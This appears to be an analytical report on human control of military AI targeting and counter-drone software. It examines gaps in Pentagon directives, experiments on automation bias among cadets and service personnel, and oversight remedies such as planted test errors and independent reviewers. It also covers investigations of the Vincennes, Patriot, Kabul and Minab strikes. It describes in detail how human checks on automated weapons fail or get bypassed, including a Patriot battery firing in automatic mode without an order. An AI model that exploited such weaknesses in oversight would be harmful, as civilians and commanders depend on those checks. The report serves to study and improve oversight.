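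Such a weapon would usually still avoid senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against urgent or mass attacks, provided the systems target only objects. The Army wants IBCS-M to protect both bases and vehicles. The Army's chief technology officer, whom Singsit quotes, described a platoon leader on the move with sensors on many vehicles, as well as the commander of a fixed base. The weapon must still pass testing and a legal review, its operators need training, and its developers must document why the exemption applies.

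A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if the department does not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover. But a single software setting may be all that separates a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one, and compliance then depends on who can change that setting.

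Anduril promises continuous updates to Lattice. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, mission, environment or targets change substantially enough to take it outside the original approval. A new icon clearly would not require one, while a new method of selecting targets probably would. The requirement is less clear for a retrained classifier that labels more objects "hostile", because the designers may regard retraining as routine maintenance even though it changes which drones the system shoots down.

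### Whether the directive covers decision-support software

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and leaves the definition of a weapon system to the department's dictionary. It probably covers Lattice when Lattice controls an interceptor, because the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon include cueing targets to an operator and prioritising selected ones. The Maven Smart System does similar work, but it serves a headquarters and sends orders to separate aircraft and other weapons. The most natural reading of the directive excludes Maven, although the text doesn't mention it and someone could argue that software which passes a strike order to a weapon has become part of the weapon.

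If DoD Directive 3000.09 covered Maven, the system would be semi-autonomous at most and would still not need senior review, as long as a person selected each target. However, developers would have to test the software against realistic enemy countermeasures, and its data sources would have to be auditable by the relevant personnel. Operators would need an interface that clearly showed which actions were theirs. These requirements are directly relevant to a targeting cell that accepts ranked proposals all day.

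CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after Trump's order, argues for widening the directive. Officials tend to apply the directive to the object that explodes, such as a drone or missile, but software increasingly combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike. The paper would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software that directs a force, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that this follows from the existing definition, which depends on the human's role, not on what the system is made of.

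The paper would also extend the directive to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but its proposed definition would leave out Maven whenever a person clicks to order the strike. The definition would cover fully automatic command software and miss cases where a tired officer approves one recommendation after another. To cover those cases, the Pentagon would need rules for software that shapes a person's choice. It would then have to decide how far those rules extend, since maps and weather forecasts shape choices too. Just Security favours a narrower revision that would tighten the definitions without overhauling the directive.

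The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to its AI generally, including software outside the directive. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI, and they call for auditable methods and data sources. These commitments are broad and have no approval process, so they don't specify when Maven's users must stop and check.

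The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the plan for putting the Pentagon's principles into practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on that plan. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April, and the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

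The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which automatically identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small sample of more than 300, so the survey doesn't show how common these problems are. It also doesn't identify Maven or Lattice as one of the ten.

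### New guidance in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, sets general conditions for AI in national security, including that systems be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An automatic defence that its operator can only halt might meet that definition, which doesn't require approval before an attack.

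The memorandum also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but only for obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not explain how to assign responsibility for a mistaken strike abroad. It separately ordered a policy on AI in national security systems, also due within 90 days, which could cover decision-support software that the weapons directive does not cover.

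Congress has considered firmer wording. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. Neither this step nor the committee stage, which the Arms Control Association covered in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, made the provision law.

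The newest guidance on drone defence, a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, is meant to get equipment to units faster by shortening approvals. The department said the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Officials should complete the legal review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the government's counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

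Quick approval matters because a base is exposed to drone attacks until it has an approved defence. But if a system will fire under conditions set in advance, people exercise much of their judgement in the reviews before deployment, and they may have only seconds later to make up for a rushed review. Reusing another unit's safety review also assumes that the new site is similar. A configuration that works at a desert outpost might be unsafe beside a town where people fly camera drones, and someone has to decide whether that difference counts as a material change.

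### How NATO and the United Kingdom phrase the rule

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, revised in 2024, use almost the same words as the American ethical principles. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The Cove, a professional education site run by the Australian Army, quotes this wording. The principles cover AI in defence as a whole, so they would apply to a system like Maven whether or not it counts as a weapon. They are less specific than Directive 3000.09, which names the officials who must approve certain weapons and defines what it means to select a target.

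A Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the wider British policy framework commits to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Control" suggests more than the American term "judgment", because a commander can exercise judgement beforehand and have no control over what the system does later. But "context-appropriate" allows less involvement when time is short. A British officer facing ten drones would still have to decide whether setting the conditions in advance was enough involvement.

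## How well people check machine recommendations

A rule that someone must approve each attack prevents mistakes only if that person can tell when the software is wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, describes "appropriate reliance" as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Researchers have run only a few experiments on this with soldiers, and the results are mixed.

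### Trusting software too much or too little

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias produces: errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software raised no alert. An operator who accepts a "hostile" label on a hobbyist's drone makes the first kind of error, and one who overlooks a school bus because the model drew no box around it makes the second.

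*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to trust one's own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine has the better record. It can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's computer.

More accurate software can make people check less. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

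### Why an approval is weak evidence of judgement

Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations in a shift, and five are wrong. If she checks each one and catches four of the errors, she approves 96. If she clicks without looking, she approves 100. A supervisor who sees four refusals but doesn't know which recommendations were wrong can't tell whether she checked carefully or refused four arbitrarily. The record of a single strike may be the same whether or not she checked the recommendation.

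Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and praised AI for turning hours of work into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Both claims can be true even if the person making the final decision knows very little about the target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software has escaped policy scrutiny because officials wrongly assume it leaves the human role intact.

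However carefully commanders think, they can't consider options that the software has already filtered out. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this problem with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the recommended one too much weight.

An organisation can also tell its people to accept doubtful recommendations. Early press reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets from Lavender, a system used to find suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and believe that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If so, an operator who approved a weak case may have been following the rules, and an investigator would need to examine the commander's judgement as well as the operator's.

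### Members of the public and West Point cadets

The most widely cited experiment on military identification used civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice images with feedback, they classified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

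In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The survey presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. People with a little knowledge may overestimate what AI can do. Confidence also mattered. Participants who had got every practice image right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every one wrong.

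These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, and they include good changes as well as bad ones. A switching rate of 16% could reflect better judgement or stubbornness.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. To look for bias, the researchers used only the easier images, where participants could check the advice against what they saw.

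| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which the participant switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with AI advice that the paper counts as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and their practice score was barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. Adjusting for practice scores helps to account for this, but only roughly, because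 the practice score was based on five images.

The last row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so a cadet whose correct first answer matched the advice seems to count as having rejected it. The number of rounds supports this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier images each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the experiment would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice on easier images. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have excluded many in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

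The task resembles drone defence more than a planned strike, because participants had only seconds to compare an object with a known set of features. A targeting cell often has to judge what a building is used for, which a picture guide can't settle. The cadets also faced no consequences for mistakes, and few have experience approving targets.

### Experiments with serving personnel and officer trainees

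*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found no automation bias in a much larger military sample. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

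Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, describes the result more fully in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. Neither his account nor the abstract gives the size of the gap. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

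This is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to machines. Its interface and participants are also closer to a real targeting cell than those in the aircraft experiments. But the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as a comparison between intelligence from AI and intelligence from human analysts, and people who are reluctant to trust the software aren't necessarily good at spotting its mistakes. The gap could mean that participants trusted the software too little or the analysts too much. An experiment also can't reproduce months of working with a system that is usually right, and the 2016 review suggests there would be more bias under those conditions.

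*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Navy test in which 36 active-duty personnel searched sonar images of the seabed for threats, a task they had trained for. Software circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates the Navy keeps secret.

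Each participant completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. One session, while they were still alert, did not include the software's circles. When alert, they detected targets no better with the software than without it. Their accuracy with the software held steady overnight, but they grew more confident in false alarms, so their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, the Navy uses such ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat.

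The steady accuracy doesn't show that the software protected tired operators, because nobody worked without it when tired. The finding about confidence probably matters more for a targeting cell. A commander should give less weight to an exhausted analyst's "very sure" at four in the morning than to the same words at noon, but may not know how long she has been awake.

In an Australian experiment, incorrect on-screen labels had no measurable effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report the experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The trainees acted as the gunner of a remote weapon and watched filmed scenes in which a stranger produced a weapon or a harmless object. The labels were correct, incorrect or absent. A first group of 54 trainees saw clear video, and a separate group of 27 saw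 darker, blurred video.

The object the stranger held affected decisions far more than the label did. When the label was wrong and the stranger wore military clothing, participants watching clear video had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly if he held a rifle, but 32% if he held an oddly shaped camera. They remained confident when they were wrong. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels, particularly in the blurred video. It also gave gunners a direct view of the person, which an officer reading a one-page target summary doesn't have.

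Wrong advice reduced performance much more in a civilian face-matching task. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that performance fell steeply in all its experiments when the AI's prediction was wrong. One possible reason for the contrast with the Australian result is that faces are hard to compare, so people look for help. If so, automation bias would be most likely where an analyst has a grainy image and little other information.

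### Whether people make fewer errors with machine support

None of these experiments with military participants shows that people made fewer errors with machine support than alone. The Navy's alert operators did no better with it, and the Australian trainees made about as many correct decisions with correct labels as with none. Smith and colleagues cite earlier military research in which imperfect automation improved detection, so the benefit may depend on the task. The published results of the Maven exercises cover only staffing and speed, so they don't show whether machine support reduced errors.

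The aircraft experiments could not have shown much benefit, because half of the advice was wrong. Some participants still used it well. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people with low practice scores, the share of switched answers that corrected a mistake rose from about 50%, the rate expected from choosing at random, to nearly 70% as knowledge and experience of AI increased.

A more accurate tool could greatly reduce errors. A cadet who identifies 77% of aircraft correctly, as in the practice rounds, would cut his error rate from 23% to 5% by accepting every suggestion from a tool that is right 95% of the time. If he overruled the tool whenever he disagreed, his error rate would still be 23%. Neither approach is what the rules require.

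Better software can also outweigh worse checking. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and operators catch 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of its outputs are wrong and get through. An improved version is wrong 1% of the time, but operators trust it more and catch only 20% of its mistakes, so 0.8% of its outputs are wrong and get through. People on the ground would be safer, unless the force used the improvement to strike five times as many targets.

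### Remedies

#### Showing uncertainty

A display that shows when the software is unsure gives operators a reason to check those cases more closely. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One assessed its own reliability better and requested human help when it predicted an error. With this classifier, people were less likely to rely on the machine when they shouldn't have or to ignore it when it was right, and they performed better as a team. Each round had only eight participants.

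The cadets also responded to information about reliability. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the matched civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. But a warning about reliability depends on the classifier's confidence scores, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar terrain.

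Explaining the software's recommendations is a related remedy. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. They also made participants more willing to approve strikes that the software supported, which helps only when the software is right. National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with more explainable recommendations, although self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

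#### Asking for a judgement first

An analyst could classify an image before the software shows its label. The face-matching paper cites preliminary evidence that this order reduces reliance on wrong advice. Both aircraft experiments used this order, and cadets still followed about one in twelve wrong suggestions. No group saw the advice first, so those experiments can't show how much the order helped.

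Having the analyst record her own identification before she sees the software's also leaves better evidence than a click on "approve". If she wrote "farm truck" before the software displayed "launcher", a reviewer can see that she changed her mind and ask why. Because the software searches the imagery first, she will usually know that it flagged something, but the display can still hide the label and confidence score until she answers. This takes extra time, and The Cove describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation. A unit with so little time might use the practice only for targets near civilians.

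#### Forcing a choice

*Anduril LatticeOS* (2026), a self-published technical note by an outside author, proposes a Lattice screen with options such as "launcher", "farm truck", "ambulance" and "can't tell" instead of "approve" and "reject". It suggests that decisions should take at most 20% longer than with approve and reject buttons, but reports no test.

The other experiments suggest that a forced choice is not enough by itself. Participants in the aircraft studies had to choose between friend and enemy, and some still switched to the wrong answer. The Navy's operators had to select an object type and a confidence rating, and tiredness still made them more confident in false alarms. A forced choice would probably help least if the screen highlighted the software's preferred answer, because choosing it would again take one click.

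#### Planting known errors

A unit could measure vigilance by mixing known false cases into the day's work. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Smith and colleagues embedded synthetic targets in real sonar data, which shows that it is technically possible in a military task. They also defined two measures that a targeting unit could use:

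Misuse = wrong cues accepted / wrong cues seen

Disuse = 1 − (correct cues accepted / correct cues seen)

If an analyst accepts two of 20 planted errors, her misuse rate is 10%. If she rejects 30 of 200 correct cues, her disuse rate is 15%. A unit needs to measure both rates, since an analyst who rejects every cue would have a misuse rate of 0%. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, because catching 18 of them is consistent with a true detection rate of about 68% to 99%.

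None of the experiments above tested whether planting errors makes people more vigilant. It might, because people tend to stop searching too early when targets are rare, and planted cases make them more common. Too many planted errors could make people less vigilant. Smith and colleagues describe research in which frequent false alarms led people to ignore alerts. An operator might also dismiss a real problem as another test. The unit would need a reliable way to remove every planted target before it reached someone who could order a strike.

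These tests show how well a person catches the software's errors, but not whether she would do better without it. To find out, a unit could copy the design of *Interacting with fallible AI*, in which participants categorised the same images first without advice and later with it. Comparing each person's two sets of answers shows whether correct advice helped her and wrong advice hurt her.

### Why two reviewers may be little better than one

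A short calculation shows how much protection is lost when reviewers share the same information. The chance that reviewers A and B both miss an error is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the reviewers are independent, the last term is B's usual miss rate. If both look at the same fused picture, the term can be much higher, because whatever misled A is likely to mislead B too.

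Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. For 40 of them, the screen shows a clue, such as a label that doesn't match the video, and each reviewer catches 90% of these errors. In the other ten, the software has combined two vehicles into one track, and nothing on the screen reveals it. Reviewer A misses four of the 40 and all ten of the others, for a total of 14 of the 50, or 28%.

Reviewer B, working alone, would also miss 28% of the errors. B misses the same ten hidden errors, so about ten get past both reviewers, compared with about four (28% of 14) if their misses were independent. A third reviewer using the same screen would catch almost none of the ten.

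A less skilled reader with separate evidence could do better. Suppose reader C catches only 60% of errors, but works from another aircraft's video without seeing the track or its label, so he is as likely to catch a hidden error as a visible one. C would then miss 40% of the 14 errors that A missed, or between five and six. His video has to come from a source that did not contribute to the fused picture, because two feeds relaying one camera's report count as only one piece of evidence. He should also give his answer before he learns what A decided.

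The experiments above didn't test a second reader of this kind, so we don't know how much one would help in practice. The added work is easier to predict. If C wrongly doubts 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, the unit has to recheck 95 of them, and someone needs the time and authority to settle each disagreement. Under pressure, a unit might adopt a rule that the fused picture always overrides C's reading, which would then no longer stop any strikes.

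## What investigators could reconstruct after mistaken attacks

Investigators of a mistaken attack want to compare what the equipment recorded with what people believed at the time. The US Navy could do this in unusual detail after one of its ships shot down an airliner in 1988. After a US strike destroyed an Iranian school in 2026, Pentagon investigators examined computer logs and targeting records, but the department has not released their report. None of the cases below involves Lattice, and officials have mentioned Maven only in connection with the school strike.

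### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes later.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and read the codes that their transponders (radio devices that reply to an identifying signal) sent back. It stored this data on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation (1988), could therefore compare the tape with the crew's testimony:

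| Shortly before launch | Recorded data | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement | Climbing steadily since take-off | Descending towards the ship |
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | A type that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

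Fogarty concluded that the sensor data was accurate and that Aegis had worked as designed. The system had the correct altitude, but the captain was mistaken about it when he decided to fire.

Fogarty attributed the gap largely to stress and expectation. Once a crew member reported the military code, others expected a fighter, and at least one seems to have unconsciously distorted later readings to fit that expectation. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment". The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment set to the airport's distance as the airliner flew away.

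The large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude, so an operator had to read the altitude from a small screen and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Aegis had correct readings of the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code, but its radar could not distinguish an Airbus from a fighter. Someone still had to infer from the readings that the aircraft was an airliner. Kahn and colleagues therefore go slightly beyond the Navy's evidence when they describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification by the computer.

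Nobody was punished, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the captain had acted reasonably given what he had been told, and placed much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle.

Investigators could not determine from the tape why anyone said "descending". They relied mainly on testimony for what people said to one another inside the ship, and the witnesses disagreed. Later analysts have offered another explanation, involving a reassigned track number. Aegis gave the airliner a new number after matching its track with another ship's, and the old number went to a distant US aircraft that was descending. If the captain asked about the old number, he could have received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. No record can show whether he would have held fire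 had he known that the airliner was climbing.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. In both cases the software misidentified the aircraft, and the Patriot crews had little other information to rely on.

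#### A wrong classification

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the accident summary that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path met the stored criteria. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply. The Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit their radar and fired in self-defence.

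The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the British board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the much narrower threat from Iraq. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms.

Even a low false-alarm rate mattered because real missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software wrongly labelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms. Roughly three in ten missile alarms would then be friendly aircraft, even if the software detected every real missile. An operator who knew that the software correctly identified 99.99% of aircraft flights could easily make the mistake of believing that an alarm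 was almost certainly genuine.

#### Missing links to other sensors

The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", here meaning separated from the wider network. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that data links would have given them.

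Another radar might have followed the Tornado from well inside Iraq, or an air controller might have known it was due to land. With only its own radar, the Patriot crew had no independent evidence against the label. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness more generally and concluded that Patriot needed better links to other sensors and a more reliable way to identify friendly aircraft.

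#### Automatic operation

Automation had a more direct role in the loss of the F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire by itself, and in Scharre's account nobody gave an order to fire.

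The officer had meant to prepare for a decision, but in that mode the order to get ready amounted to the decision to strike. A log containing only the order would not show this. An investigator would also need a record of the mode at that moment and some evidence of whether the officer knew which mode was set.

The Defense Science Board said that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. This makes it harder to fault a crew for trusting it. The public findings on the two losses include no record of any crew member being disciplined. British boards of inquiry look for causes and don't assign blame, and the American board studied the system as a whole.

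The British board never established for certain why the Tornado failed to identify itself. It thought a power failure in the aircraft's transponder was the most likely reason, and that the crew probably didn't know about it. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, so outsiders can see its conclusions but not most of the data behind them.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack.

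#### How analysts read the video

Surveillance drones had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Analysts saw Ahmadi's white Corolla stop at a place they linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch. Men then loaded containers into the car. The analysts took the containers for explosives, but they held water that Ahmadi was bringing home from his office.

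Each observation was roughly accurate. There was a white Corolla, and men did put heavy containers in it. But the analysts judged every new event against the belief that they were following a bomber, and almost nothing in an aid worker's ordinary day could disprove it. More hours of video gave them more apparent confirmation. Unlike in the Patriot cases, the public findings attribute the identification to people and mention no software that classified the car.

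The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. His team saw a child in the area two minutes before the launch when it rewatched the video. He thought the child was easy to miss in real time. Reviewers can pause a recording and already know what to look for, so finding a child in the footage doesn't prove that the operators were careless.

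#### Why nobody was disciplined

Said found no violation of the law, including the law of war, and left discipline to the commanders. The heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended changes to procedures but no punishments, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said there had been a breakdown in process that did not result from negligence or misconduct.

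That reasoning has some force, because several people each made a judgement that looked defensible given what the others had told them. It also means that the more people in a unit share a decision, the less likely any one of them is to answer for it. Steven Kwon, the head of the aid group, condemned the outcome.

The military defended the strike for more than two weeks and admitted the mistake only after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements. Redacted documents that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit and reported in January 2023 show that analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. Said's full report remains classified, so outsiders can't tell who first concluded that the car was the Corolla in the warnings, how sure that person was, or whether anyone objected.

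Said had recommended that units assign someone to challenge the prevailing interpretation. The Biden administration also built up Pentagon teams to prevent civilian harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Four and a half years later, most of those teams were gone.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

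The Pentagon has not released its report, so nearly everything the public knows about the investigation comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the most detailed account. The Los Angeles Times carried it and several other outlets retold it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

#### What the investigation has found

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two days later, President Trump told reporters, without evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school.

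The Pentagon opened a formal investigation. An official told NPR that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). They also examined intelligence databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That is more evidence than the Navy had in 1988. But in July, Trump said, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there".

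#### The outdated target data

The accounts agree most about the outdated data. The school stood on former land of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data. The error resembles the outdated depot entry in the earlier clinic example.

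The change of use was visible in commercial satellite images, which show walls and entrances separating the school from the base by about 2017, and play markings and a soccer pitch in 2018. In 2019 a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

The Free Press Journal, citing earlier reporting by The New York Times, says that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This doesn't quite fit, because an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. The image may have been older than reported, or it may have shown them without anyone recognising a school. It is impossible to tell which without seeing the image. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that it was unclear whether anyone had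 asked for a comparison of new images with old ones.

Senior commanders may have had a more direct warning. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's systems flagged some Iranian target records as out of date, and that commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Two of the sources said commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. If they are right, someone knew about the general problem with the data before the attack and accepted the risk.

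#### Fewer people to check

The White House wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is easier to excuse when forces are responding to an attack than when they are striking targets chosen in advance. The school had been chosen in advance, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it had to be hit that morning.

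Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although SAN says the command later refilled a few posts. No one on the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the target. A reviewer who checked only the main database would have seen the same wrong entry as everyone else.

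#### Whether Maven played a role

No published finding or on-the-record official statement establishes what Maven did in this case. In March, Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 120 House Democrats asked in writing whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly.

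The anonymous officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg said that the site went into Maven with its wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and later emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

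This account does not establish who or what recommended the school. Maven's software may have ranked it, or planners may have chosen it from a list that Maven displayed. The officials did not describe a score, ranking or model output for the site. They may have had reasons to stress the software's role in a failure that involved their own department.

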